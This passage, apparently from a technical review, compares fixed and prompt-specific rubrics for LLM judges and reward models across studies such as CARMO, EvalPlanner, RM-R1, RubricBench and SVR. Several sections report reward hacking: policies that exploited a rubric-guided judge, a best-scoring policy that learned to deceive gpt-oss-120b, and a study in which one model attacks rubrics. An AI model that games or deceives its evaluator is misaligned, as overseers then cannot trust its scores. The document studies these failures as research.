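| Essay | 0 | 1 |

Both c and R average 1/2. Their product is 1 only in the first row, so it averages 1/4, and the covariance is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 0. The criterion predicts quality perfectly within each task, with a correlation of +1 in maths and −1 in essays, but a reward model that applies one weight to both tasks gains nothing from the criterion.

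### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter

The theorem proves that a troublesome R exists, but it may not be a reward anyone wants. For most ordinary rubrics, "has an even number of letters" would come close to being such a reward, and no user cares about that. Gupta and colleagues describe their results as insight into failure modes "rather than a theoretical refutation" of how fixed criteria perform in practice.

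The theorem also covers only weighted sums. In the four-case example, let m be 1 for maths and 0 for an essay. Like c, m has no correlation with quality, so no weighted sum of the two helps predict it. Yet quality is exactly 1 − c − m + 2cm, so a judge that considers c and m together can predict it every time. Implicit aggregation allows this kind of combination.

Even adding up the criterion scores would work if the criterion were "shows working when the task calls for it". The same wording can be used for every prompt, and the criterion correlates perfectly with quality as long as the judge knows which tasks call for working. "Helpful" works in much the same way. But the judge then has to decide what to look for, which the criterion was written to specify.

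A more serious problem is that the theorem also applies to CARMO. CARMO has a language model write new criteria for each prompt, and when the researchers train a small model to do this, they ask for exactly five. Let s₁ through s₅ be a response's scores on the five criteria written for its prompt, in order. The first criterion changes from prompt to prompt, but s₁ still assigns one number to each pair of prompt and response, and the same holds for the other four. These five functions are a finite set, so some true reward is uncorrelated with all of them. CARMO's main version lets the model choose how many criteria to write, but the model's maximum output length still limits the number.

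The point is even clearer with a single criterion (n = 1). Suppose that criterion is a judge's final score, however the judge arrived at it. By the theorem, some true reward is uncorrelated with that score, even if the judge is a panel of the world's best experts. Because the result holds for every possible scorer, it is no reason to prefer one over another.

The paper's appendix doesn't close this gap. Gupta and colleagues only conjecture informally that adaptive criteria escape the theorem. In their sketch, the reward comes first and the model generates new criteria for it, whereas in the theorem the mathematician picks a reward to defeat criteria that are already fixed. A developer who knew the reward in advance could also write a fixed criterion for it. A real criteria writer sees only the prompt, perhaps with some responses or a reference answer, and has to guess what would make a response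 good. Experiments are needed to show how well it guesses.

Gupta and colleagues' Theorem 1 compares two reward models with the same number of criteria, one of which includes some that are irrelevant to quality, and concludes that the model with only relevant criteria has the smaller error. They assume rather than show that CARMO is the model with only relevant criteria. The conclusion also doesn't follow from their stated assumptions. A model with one useless criterion and one that has a 0.9 correlation with quality explains 81% of the variance in quality, whereas a model with two relevant criteria that are uncorrelated with each other and each have a 0.1 correlation with quality explains 2%.

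In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from Theorem 2: as tasks become more diverse, the probability that a fixed rubric stays aligned with the true reward "approaches zero regardless of how carefully it is designed". The theorem can't support this because it contains no probability distribution over rewards. The claim would be roughly right if true rewards pointed in random directions, because n criteria in a space of d dimensions would then explain on average n/d of the variance, which shrinks towards zero as d grows. But people's wishes aren't random, since nearly everyone wants an email, a proof and a recipe to be accurate and to answer the request.

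### What CARMO achieved in practice

The criteria that Gupta and colleagues call dynamic are prompt-specific rubrics in the sense used here. In the two-stage version, a model writes criteria from the prompt alone and then compares two responses using them. In the one-stage version, the model writes the criteria and judges the responses in a single answer. With GPT-4o, the two-stage version did better on nearly every part of RewardBench. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to stability, since the two-stage version applies the same criteria to all responses to a prompt.

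The criteria can be general even when the question is specific. For "How many ounces are there in a pint?", the model's criteria were accuracy, clarity, conciseness and relevance. The accuracy criterion is that the response gives the correct number of ounces, but the criterion doesn't include that number, so the judge still has to supply it.

The most useful comparison is with a standard judging prompt that names six fixed qualities: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The table gives each judge's average accuracy (%) across the four RewardBench categories.

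| Judge | Six fixed qualities | CARMO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.7 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4 | 90.1 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.1 | 87.8 |

The paper reports that GPT-4o mini scores 85.7% on difficult chat under CARMO, 20 points higher than with the fixed qualities. But the model's published scores for the six parts of that category average 69.0%, so the larger figure is almost certainly a mistake, and the table uses the smaller one. With that correction, three of the judges gain about 1.6 points and GPT-4 gains nothing.

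Some of that difference may have nothing to do with the criteria, because CARMO's prompt asks for detailed feedback while the standard one asks for a short explanation, and only the standard prompt lets the judge declare a tie. On RewardBench's maths problems, CARMO lowered accuracy for four of the six judges tested, by 2 to 5 points, though GPT-4o gained 9. Maths is the usual example of a task that needs its own criteria, so this result is hard to reconcile with the theory that such criteria help. It makes more sense on Saha and colleagues' view, since a list written for a maths problem still doesn't make the judge work through the steps.

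Gupta and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo relabel UltraFeedback's responses using CARMO, then trained policies on the new labels. Llama 3 8B trained with DPO on these labels had a win rate of 17.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 14.1% when trained on the original labels. After correction for response length, the win rates were 19.3% and 16.9%. Policies trained on CARMO's labels also did better in the other tests, with Mistral 7B as the policy, and with SWEPO, the group's extension of DPO to several responses at once.

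The original labels came from an earlier GPT-4 that used four fixed aspects, so the newer judge may explain part of the improvement. Correcting for length reduced the gain in all four comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, which suggests that training on CARMO's labels also made the policies write more. Length is one of the superficial features that CARMO is meant to guard against. None of the experiments measured reward hacking directly.

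### Planning an evaluation

EvalPlanner, a judge developed by Saha and colleagues, first reads the instruction and writes a plan for evaluating answers to it, which doesn't have to include criteria. It then carries out the plan on the two responses and gives a verdict. The researchers collect the first plans without showing the model the responses, so each plan has to be a general method for its instruction.

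The published plans are very different. The plan for a request for a discriminatory joke about disabled people is close to an ordinary rubric, with criteria for respect and empathy and a scale from 1 to 5. The plan for a triangle problem contains a full solution, ending in 76°, followed by criteria for accuracy, completeness and relevance. The plan for a Python function that separates groups of parentheses lists test inputs and expected outputs.

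The Python plan also shows how task-specific standards can go wrong. The user says that the groups of parentheses are balanced, but the plan requires the function to report an error when they aren't. A judge that followed the plan strictly could fail a correct program for omitting a check the user never asked for. A general criterion such as "correct" wouldn't have introduced that mistake.

Nobody had written model plans for the judge to imitate, so the researchers used the judge's own successes and failures:

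- They collected about 22,000 pairs of responses in which the better one was known. For maths, one response had the right final answer and the other didn't. For chat, the worse response was an answer to an altered version of the instruction.
- For each instruction, the model wrote five plans and carried out each one eight times, four times with the responses in each order. An attempt counted as correct if it picked the better response.
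- They fine-tuned the model on correct attempts, then used DPO to make correct attempts more probable than incorrect ones.
- They repeated the DPO step on new instructions, with attempts written by the improved model.

In the published formula, the two attempts in each DPO pair share the same plan, so the plan's contribution cancels out of DPO's comparison. Under that formula, DPO directly trains the judge to carry out plans better and changes the plans only indirectly, although Saha and colleagues describe the training as improving both.

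The judge trained from Llama 3.1 70B scored 93.9% on RewardBench, up from 84.0% before training. A second version, trained from Llama 3.3 70B, scored 93.8%. On 205 pairs that test whether a response meets every constraint in a prompt, the two versions gained 12 and 13 points. Checklists were designed for this kind of task, so planning doesn't seem to make the judge worse at checking individual requirements.

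### A list of criteria against a free plan

Saha and colleagues also tested whether the form of the plan matters. They replaced the open planning prompt with two alternatives, one that asked for a list of criteria and another that asked for verification questions. The table also includes three results from a related experiment with the same seed model.

| Judge | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Seed model, no training | 84.0% |
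| Trained, plan is a list of criteria | 83.9% |
| Trained, plan is a list of verification questions | 84.8% |
| Trained to give only a verdict | 86.2% |
| Trained, unconstrained plan | 86.8% |
| Trained, unconstrained plan, then DPO | 90.5% |

The unconstrained plan beat the list of criteria by 2.9 points, which is the most direct evidence in the paper that a judge does better when it isn't confined to criteria. But the model wrote a new list for each instruction, so the result isn't evidence against fixed criteria. The experiment didn't include a judge that used the same list for every instruction, which might have done better or worse.

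The extra 2.9 points could also come from solving the problem first, since the open prompt invites the model to include a step-by-step reference answer and the triangle plan has one. That would match the large effect of reference answers on Prometheus. All the training prompts in this experiment were maths problems, where lists of criteria are weakest. Switching the training prompts from maths to chat lowered the fully trained judge's accuracy on reasoning by 4.1 points and raised it on difficult chat by 3.1, so the same comparison on chat prompts might have come out differently. The experiment also used only one seed model and one benchmark.

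Perhaps most surprisingly, a judge trained to give only a verdict, with no plan, came within 0.6 points of the unconstrained planner and did better than judges that wrote either kind of list. Planning showed a clear benefit only after DPO, and Saha and colleagues don't report results for a list-writing judge after DPO.

On JudgeBench, which includes subtly wrong answers, the result depended on the seed model. Full training raised Llama 3.1 from 50.3% to 50.9%, a difference of about two pairs out of 350, and Llama 3.3 from 48.6% to 56.6%. The Llama 3.1 version gained 13 points on reasoning but lost 6 on knowledge and 4 on maths. If planning reliably supplied the checking that lists leave out, both versions should have improved noticeably on this benchmark in particular.

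### Reasoning judges with and without rubrics

*RM-R1* (2025) provides a cleaner comparison. Chen, Li and colleagues, who are not the group behind the rubric survey, trained Qwen2.5 32B by reinforcement learning to choose between two responses, with a reward of 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. In the first run, the model could reason in any format. In the second, the prompt told it to write a rubric first. In the third, the prompt told it to classify the task as "chat" or "reasoning", then write a weighted rubric for chat tasks but solve the problem itself for reasoning tasks. For the final RM-R1 judge, they first trained the model on reasoning written by stronger models. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

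| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Free reasoning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| With rubrics and sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| Full RM-R1 | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Rubrics added about a point each on difficult chat and safety, but nothing on reasoning. Sorting the tasks then added 2.1 points on reasoning. These results fit the pattern one would expect from Saha and colleagues' examples of the essay and the maths problem, in which criteria help when the judge has several qualities to weigh and solving the problem helps when there is one right answer.

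These differences are small, though, and RewardBench is poorly suited to measuring them. The same model trained to output only its choice, without reasoning, scored 90.9% on RewardBench, higher than either free reasoning or rubrics without sorting. The full RM-R1 judge had a clearer advantage on two other benchmarks, where it beat the choice-only model by 3.7 and 7.1 points, but the comparison with and without rubrics covers only RewardBench.

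RM-R1's rubrics aren't always very specific, either. For a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the judge gave accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. The researchers present this as a success because the judge put accuracy first and then found errors in the worse answer. One of the errors it listed was the inclusion of vision loss. Sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause loss of sight, so the judge was probably wrong on that point, even though it was right to put accuracy first.

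Judges that are free to reason often produce their own criteria. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained judges by reinforcement learning and found that they learned to outline criteria, write reference answers and recheck whether each response was correct. DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes its own principles for each prompt, scored 86.0% on RewardBench in RM-R1's comparison. It differs from RM-R1 in its starting model and training data, so the gap between their scores is weak evidence about the effect of criteria.

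Reasoning can also make a rubric more useful. Pan and colleagues found that written reasoning improved verdicts on single criteria in RubricEval. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges of research agents and found that reasoning helped mainly when strong judges assessed a finished report against a rubric. It had mixed effects when they had to follow the agent's steps. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, another 2026 comparison found that rubrics gave only a marginal improvement while using more than eight times as much computation, and that reasoning models were about 10 points more accurate than models that didn't reason.

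All of these comparisons test judges on existing responses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also trained policies. They treated the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as correct, and trained smaller judges to reproduce them. They also gave a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt, written by gpt-oss-120b. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 1 is perfect, from 0.42 to 0.61 before training and from 0.88 to 0.90 after training. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 0.89 without rubrics.

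The two trained judges look equally good on that test, but they produced very different policies. Policies trained with the rubric-guided judge scored well with it but poorly with gpt-oss-120b, a clear case of reward hacking. Policies trained with the reasoning judge scored well with both. However, Liu and colleagues found that the best-scoring policy had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b as well, so this wasn't a real success for reasoning.

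The comparison was also not quite equal, because the reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. Judges that learned to reason without it led to reward hacking, much as the rubric-guided judge did. The written reasoning shows both what gpt-oss-120b looks for and how it checks, while a rubric lists only what to look for.

### What fixed criteria are still good for

One argument for fixed criteria is that they make scores comparable. If every response is scored on the same "honest" item, a developer can see whether honesty fell after an update, or whether a model is less honest in medicine than in law. If each prompt has its own list, a change in the average score could come from the lists rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues admit that CARMO may generate different criteria each time it runs. Comparability matters more for evaluation than for training, since DPO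 and GRPO only compare responses to the same prompt.

Stable criteria don't guarantee a correct standard, though. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested five judges with rubrics that a language model had rewritten for clarity without seeing any human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people than before.

A short fixed list is also easier to audit, because a safety team can debate 23 rules in an afternoon but nobody will read 130,000 checklists. Model-written lists need that scrutiny because they have gaps, which *RubricBench* (2026) measures by comparing them with human-written ones. But reading a list can't show whether the judge applies it. When Bagaria and colleagues reversed a criterion's meaning, the small judge they tested usually gave the same verdict.

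The third defence is that some faults matter in every task, so a fixed item can check for them. RLCF's universal question is one such item. "Invents no facts" would be another, and it would have caught the reply about phoning the landlord twice.

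## Whether models can write the criteria a task needs

Criteria written for each prompt avoid the weakness of fixed criteria only if they cover what the task needs. For the landlord email, a model might write criteria for a clear subject line and a choice of visit times but none about Friday. That rubric would be little better than "helpful, honest, harmless, clear". In March 2026 *RubricBench* compared model-written rubrics with human-written ones and found the model-written ones far worse. Later studies give conflicting reasons for the gap, and some report ways to narrow it.

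### The same judges with three kinds of rubric

The benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a human label for the better one. The researchers took the pairs from existing preference datasets and kept only those that were difficult in at least one of three ways: the instruction combined several requirements, some of them unstated; the worse response looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, had better formatting or sounded more confident; or judge models made two or more reasoning errors when they evaluated the pair.

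Expert annotators then wrote a rubric for each instruction without seeing the responses. Most rubrics have four to six yes/no items, and they include requirements that the user only implied, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. Two annotators worked separately on each instruction, and a senior reviewer kept the items they agreed on.

Each judge chose between the responses with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

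| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

GPT-5.1 gained 3 points from its own rubric and another 28 from the human one. Poor judging can't explain most of that difference, because human evaluators, on a sample of 100 pairs, were also right more often with the human rubrics (92%) than with Gemini's (61%).

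A bad rubric does more harm when the judge is told to rely on it alone. The prompt for one of the main methods tells the judge to base its whole evaluation on the checklist, so a judge that notices a missing deadline can't take it into account if the checklist doesn't mention deadlines. WildBench, by contrast, tells its judge not to limit itself to the checklist.

Extra computation didn't help the models. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% when it sampled 4 rubrics per instruction and 46.8% when it sampled 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics made little difference either. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two items drawn at random from the human rubric.

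### A savings question with no interest rate

Some of the worst failures came from requests that a good response shouldn't simply carry out. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". Response A asked for the interest rate and gave no figure. Response B assumed a rate of 3% and calculated the savings.

The answer depends heavily on what the user left out. A single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 at 3% a year (120,000 × 1.03³⁰) and to about 519,000 at 5%. If the user meant to save 120,000 every year, the total at 3% is about 5.7 million. Response B can get all its arithmetic right and still be wrong by a factor of about twenty if it mistakes yearly saving for a single deposit, or the reverse.

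The human-written rubric required the response to notice the missing information, avoid calculating with guessed values and ask the user for the real ones, so A wins under it. The model-written rubric required the arithmetic to be correct given the assumptions, so B passed and A failed for not giving a number. A policy trained on such verdicts would learn to guess missing values instead of asking for them.

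The human rubric is open to dispute, though. A third response could calculate the result at 3%, say clearly that the rate is a guess, and ask for the correct rate. Many people would like that response best, but it would fail the second item.

The same thing happened when a user wanted Java code to translate every possible SQL query into the format used by the database MongoDB. The human rubric required the response to admit that covering every case was unrealistic. The model's rubric called for particular software libraries and so favoured a response that falsely claimed to cover everything.

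On safety prompts, three methods that used Gemini 3 Flash to write rubrics scored between 25% and 29%, well below chance. With human rubrics, the same model scored about 90%. The model-written criteria tended to check whether the response gave the user what they wanted, even when the response should have been a refusal. RLCF's checklists seem to have had the same bias.

### When is a criterion missing or invented?

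*RubricBench* also compares the criteria themselves, using two measures:

recall = human criteria that the model's rubric includes / all human criteria

hallucination rate = model criteria that match no human criterion / all model criteria

Suppose the human rubric for the landlord email has the four items about the recipient, length, date and deadline. A model writes five items: the email gives 3 March, asks for repair by Friday, is polite, has a clear subject line, and offers times for a visit. Only the date and deadline match the human rubric, so the model's recall is 2/4, or 50%, and its hallucination rate is 3/5, or 60%. Politeness counts as a hallucination even though Sam would surely want it.

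Across five methods of writing rubrics, recall ranged from 26% to 54% and the hallucination rate from 54% to 76%. CheckEval had the highest recall, probably because it starts from broad criteria that people chose.

The hallucination rate also penalizes long lists. One method produced 15.4 criteria on average. Even if these included each of the five items in a typical human rubric once, the other ten or so would give it a hallucination rate of about 68%. The matching rule is strict as well, since two criteria match only if essentially the same responses would meet both.

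A different test in the same paper gives a much milder result. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was for its instruction. It put 17.9% of the model-written criteria in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones. So most of the "hallucinations" are better described as criteria that the annotators didn't write.

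Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, compared model-written rubrics with physicians' rubrics from HealthBench, using a score that combines recall with the share of model criteria that match. The score was about 0.5 when a judge rated how similar the criteria were, but as low as 0.1 under a stricter definition of a match. The recall and hallucination figures are therefore useful for comparing methods under one matching rule, but mean little by themselves.

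The gap in accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on matching criteria, though it is affected by the filters, which favoured pairs that mislead judges. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 38.8% without a rubric, below the 50% expected from guessing, and a judge would rarely do so badly on ordinary pairs. The annotators also had help that the models didn't, because for some safety and reasoning tasks the researchers tested the human rubrics on other responses to check that they separated good from bad.

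Model-written rubrics seem to do less harm elsewhere. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, replacing physicians' rubrics with ones a model wrote without a reference answer lowered the trained policy's HealthBench score by less than 3 points. This score measures the policy rather than a judge, but the small drop is a reason not to assume that every model-written rubric lowers a judge's performance by 25 points.

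### Mistakes judges make with a good rubric

Accuracy did not exceed about 85% even with the human rubrics. Some of the remaining errors probably come from debatable labels, but the published examples include several clear mistakes by the judge.

In one case, the user needed code for spacing out planets, and the rubric required a complete function to replace the old one. The judge wrote that one response failed this requirement, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another case, the rubric required a real American football quarterback and screenplay format. The judge picked a screenplay about a fictional player because it met four of the five items. Both are aggregation errors, like preferring Reply C to Reply D when the deadline is essential.

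A third pair, about drinking enough water, tied on every item. The judge broke the tie by adding a criterion about healthy habits. For the SQL request, it based its decision on one item, whether the code would compile. The response it chose compiled only because it had comments in place of the conversion code.

### When a checklist helps at all

Furuhashi and colleagues asked in 2025 whether judges need a checklist for every response. They had GPT-4o write checklists using six prompts, then tested the checklists with eight judges ranging from small open models to GPT-4o. They used two datasets, one with 885 pairs of responses, many designed to fool judges, and one with 250 single responses that experts had scored from 1 to 5.

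They used the checklist only when a judge's verdict was uncertain. Each judge first evaluated every item ten times without the checklist, and received it only if the verdicts varied enough. With a threshold of two dissenting votes, for example, a judge that split seven to three would get the checklist, but one that split nine to one would not.

When judges compared two responses, using checklists selectively significantly improved accuracy in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B improved with all six types, while four other judges improved with none. Six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist. When judges scored single responses, selective use produced no significant improvement in any of the 48 combinations.

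A checklist can also add demands the user never made. One task was to name the programming language of a short piece of code written in C. One checklist item was whether the response recognised the "printf" function as characteristic of C. Experts and Qwen2.5-7B without the checklist both gave the response 5 out of 5, but Qwen2.5-7B gave it a lower score with the checklist.

To find out which checklist items were harmful, Furuhashi and colleagues removed them one at a time and checked whether Qwen2.5-7B's scores moved closer to the human ones. In checklists that had made the judge less accurate, removing an item helped in about 40% of cases. But when the researchers read the most harmful items, they considered more than 85% of them reasonable, and 77% of those reasonable items overlapped with criteria that people had written.

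Furuhashi and colleagues suspect the human scores are part of the problem. The experts' scores correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. If the experts sometimes overlooked a word limit, a judge that always checked it would agree with them less often. Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-7B misapplied good criteria, which seems likely given its weak results on RubricEval.

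Chance probably played a part too. Removing most items barely changed the scores. For a request to rewrite an email, two questions about the subject line and the professional tone counted as helpful in one checklist and harmful in another, though their wording was identical in both.

### A shared bank of criteria

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that models write poor rubrics because their criteria describe what a good response looks like. Two closely matched responses may both be clear and complete, so a useful criterion must distinguish between them. The paper's method, SVR, learns such criteria from pairs where the better response is known.

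A language model first proposes criteria that the better response in each pair meets more fully, and these go into a shared bank. The method then finds pairs that the bank ranks wrongly or correctly by only a narrow margin, and has the model write plausible but inferior responses to the same prompts. The model proposes new criteria to tell the responses apart in these harder cases, and the method removes weak or repetitive criteria. After three rounds on about 36,600 prompts, the bank held 1,024 criteria.

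For a new prompt, a small network selects six criteria before the judge sees any responses. The judge compares the two responses on each one, and the method adds up the results:

F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + … + α₆w₆z₆

Here αᵢ is the criterion's relevance to this prompt, wᵢ is its general importance, and zᵢ is the judge's comparison, from −1.25 to 1.25. If only the first response passes and the judge also prefers it, zᵢ is 1.25. If both pass but the judge slightly prefers the second, zᵢ is −0.25. The first response wins if F is positive.

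With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, SVR scored 82.8% on *RubricBench*. The same judge scored 83.1% with human rubrics and 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. Four other judges, which were not used to train the bank, scored between 77% and 82% with it.

The details make this apparently complete solution less convincing as evidence about task-specific criteria. The judge scored 81.5% when it used only the single highest-ranked criterion. Coding and science account for nearly half of the benchmark, yet the selector chose criteria classed as coding or science only 34 times in more than 45,000 selections. SVR still scored above 82% in both areas, and knowledge of what each task required can't explain those scores.

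A few general criteria may suit this benchmark unusually well. The filters favoured pairs in which the worse response is longer or more polished, so a criterion such as "sticks to what the user asked for" would often pick the better response. Scoring a rule that always chooses the shorter response would be a simple check. SVR also learned from HelpSteer3, one of the datasets that supplied the benchmark's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the bank could still reflect the preferences of that dataset's annotators.

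SVR and the human rubrics were each right on about 13% of pairs where the other was wrong. When a user asked for a rewritten personal statement, SVR preferred a list of suggestions to the rewrite, much as RLCF's early policies wrote overviews of a response. When another user pasted 29 numbers with no explanation, it preferred a confident calculation to a question about what the numbers meant. The bank had no criterion about asking for clarification, so SVR would probably fail on the savings question too.

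### Self-written rubrics on ordinary benchmarks

In the same study, Sun and colleagues got a less favorable result for prompt-specific rubrics when they tested gpt-oss-120b on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, whose pairs were not filtered to expose bad rubrics. The table shows accuracy in percent for selected categories and the average over all twelve.

| Category | No rubric | Self-written rubric | SVR |
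|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 96.1 | 80.7 | 95.5 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 88.8 | 72.9 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 67.5 | 70.2 | 81.9 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 83.3 | 84.4 | 72.4 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 93.9 | 79.2 | 96.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 91.1 | 72.5 | 94.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 87.0 | 78.5 | 87.2 |

The judge scored 8.5 points lower on average when it wrote its own rubric. The largest drops, of about 15 to 19 points, were on both kinds of chat and on RM-Bench's easy and normal pairs, where the judge had been right at least 88% of the time without a rubric. It gained nearly 3 points on precise instructions, the task that checklists suit best. SVR avoided the overall loss but barely improved on the unaided judge, and it made the judge much worse on safety.

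The prompt's instruction to use only the rubric probably caused some of the 8.5-point loss, because the judge had to ignore anything the rubric didn't cover. Rerunning the test with the rubric as advice would show how much of the loss came from that restriction.

Sun and colleagues found no average benefit from self-written rubrics even on *RubricBench*, where the original study found that they helped every judge. Five judges averaged 57.4% accuracy without a rubric and 57.3% with their own. GPT-4o mini fell from 56.1% to 51.8%, whereas in the original study it rose from 40.2% to 46.7%. The two studies used the same model and the same pairs, but their accuracy figures without a rubric differ by 16 points. Small gains from self-written rubrics are hard to trust when the set-up affects accuracy that much.

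### Finding the criteria and choosing among them

A model-written rubric can lack a criterion because the model never generated it, or generated it and left it out. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) separated these cases using legal due diligence, the checks a company makes before a purchase or major contract. They developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on four others, each with 5 to 17 documents and an expert rubric of 58 to 73 items.

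GPT-5.6 Sol searched the documents for criteria in several ways. It proposed criteria freely, went through the contracts clause by clause, followed people and companies across documents, and checked stated facts against the tables. This produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task, which together covered 87.6% of the expert criteria.

Four hundred criteria are too many to mark a memo against, so the researchers narrowed them to 60. When they used the expert rubric to choose the best 60, those criteria still covered 87.6% of it. Their automatic selector, which couldn't see the expert rubric, covered only 34.9%. They conclude that selecting criteria is now a bigger problem than generating them.

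The selector was crude, however. It ranked each criterion by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours, on the assumption that a requirement the model kept repeating was probably important, so it tends to choose several versions of the same requirement. Two selectors based on language models did worse on a measure that combines coverage with precision, but a better method might recover much of the loss.

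A single request to GPT-5.6 Sol already covered about 78% of the expert criteria, averaged over three kinds of task, so some of the selection problem may come from generating hundreds of candidates. GPT-5.6 Sol also matched its criteria to the experts', and no person checked the matches.

These tasks may also be unusually favourable to a model. One expert criterion requires the summary to include a total contract value of $43.2 million, which a model can find by reading the contract. For the savings question, a model has no document in which to find the criterion "ask for the interest rate".

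The study's results do match *RubricBench*'s finding that repeating the same request achieves little. Each new way of searching the documents raised coverage by 6 to 10 points during development, whereas generating more criteria in the existing ways added at most 1.5 points.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, found something similar when they revised rubrics in stages. They measured how well each rubric's ranking of eight models' responses correlated with an expert rubric's ranking. The correlation averaged 0.364 over four benchmarks for the best of five drafts by GPT-5.1. It was 0.362 after they added criteria from the other four drafts, and still 0.362 after they checked the prompt for requirements that the rubric had missed.

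The improvement came from looking at responses. The model wrote deliberately poor responses that the rubric might let through, and a reviewer listed their faults, which raised agreement to 0.388. The model then wrote a response meant to satisfy every criterion, and the reviewer listed what was still missing, which raised agreement to 0.395. Removing misleading criteria raised it to 0.408. The model had apparently listed most of the explicit requirements at the first attempt but needed example responses to produce the rest. RLCF's checklists were written from sample responses for the same reason.

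### Borrowing from experts' rubrics

For each new health question, *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found the 20 most similar HealthBench questions and gave Qwen3-14B the rubrics physicians had written for them as examples.

Physician-written responses were scored with both the model's rubrics and the expert rubrics. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when the model had no examples, 0.47 with randomly chosen examples and 0.55 with the most similar ones. Fine-tuning the model on the expert rubrics gave 0.46, so choosing relevant examples worked better than fine-tuning.

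When the model was given similar examples, the share of expert criteria it missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of its own criteria that matched no expert criterion fell from 56% to 42%. These figures depend on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. Under a looser threshold, only 9% of the criteria written without examples had no match. The examples also made the rubrics more repetitive.

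One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. Without examples, the model wrote sensible but general criteria about urgency and hospital transfer. With examples, it added practical ones, such as preparing for transport and monitoring mother and baby in the meantime. Neither rubric included the physicians' penalty for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself.

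Both rubrics also had errors in their weights. One gave −10 points to "Avoids recommending unsafe or unproven interventions", which would penalize a response for being safe. The pitfall criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* could have had the same error.

Dhole and Agichtein also compared criteria of different breadth, all from HealthBench. Judges were most accurate with criteria for the particular question, followed by 37 criteria shared among groups of similar questions. Five fixed criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, often produced ties because good and bad responses both passed. This is direct evidence for expert-written, task-specific criteria, but the test was easy because a model had written each bad response to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions, so a specific criterion would readily fail it.

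The method reduces the need for experts but doesn't remove it, because someone has to write the first few thousand rubrics. It also works best for questions that resemble earlier ones. Unusual requests have the fewest useful examples, and they are also where a general rubric is most likely to miss something.

### Whether newer models do better

Scores on *RubricBench* have hardly changed. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% with its own rubrics and 61.1% without them. Tkachenko and colleagues reached 59.8% with GPT-5.1 and their staged method, counting only pairs whose scores differed clearly. Letting an AI agent construct the rubric without a prescribed method gave 59.3%, and rubric generators trained in advance, some on preference data, scored between 52% and 58%.

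Agreement with expert rubrics is also moderate for models released after GPT-5.1. *GenRubric* (2026) tested models as rubric writers on 700 questions about health, finance, law and research. The rank correlation with expert rubrics was 0.43 for GPT-5.2 and 0.41 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Progress is clearer in how hard the rubrics are to exploit. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) had Claude Opus 5 attack rubrics written by eleven models. On the 45 hardest tasks, the attacks succeeded against 96% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's rubrics and 67% of Sonnet 5's. The rate was 71% for Opus 4.8 and 36% for Opus 5. Opus 5 also judged which attacks had succeeded, so its own result should be read with some caution, but rubrics from three versions of GPT-5.6 did nearly as well, at 42% to 51%.

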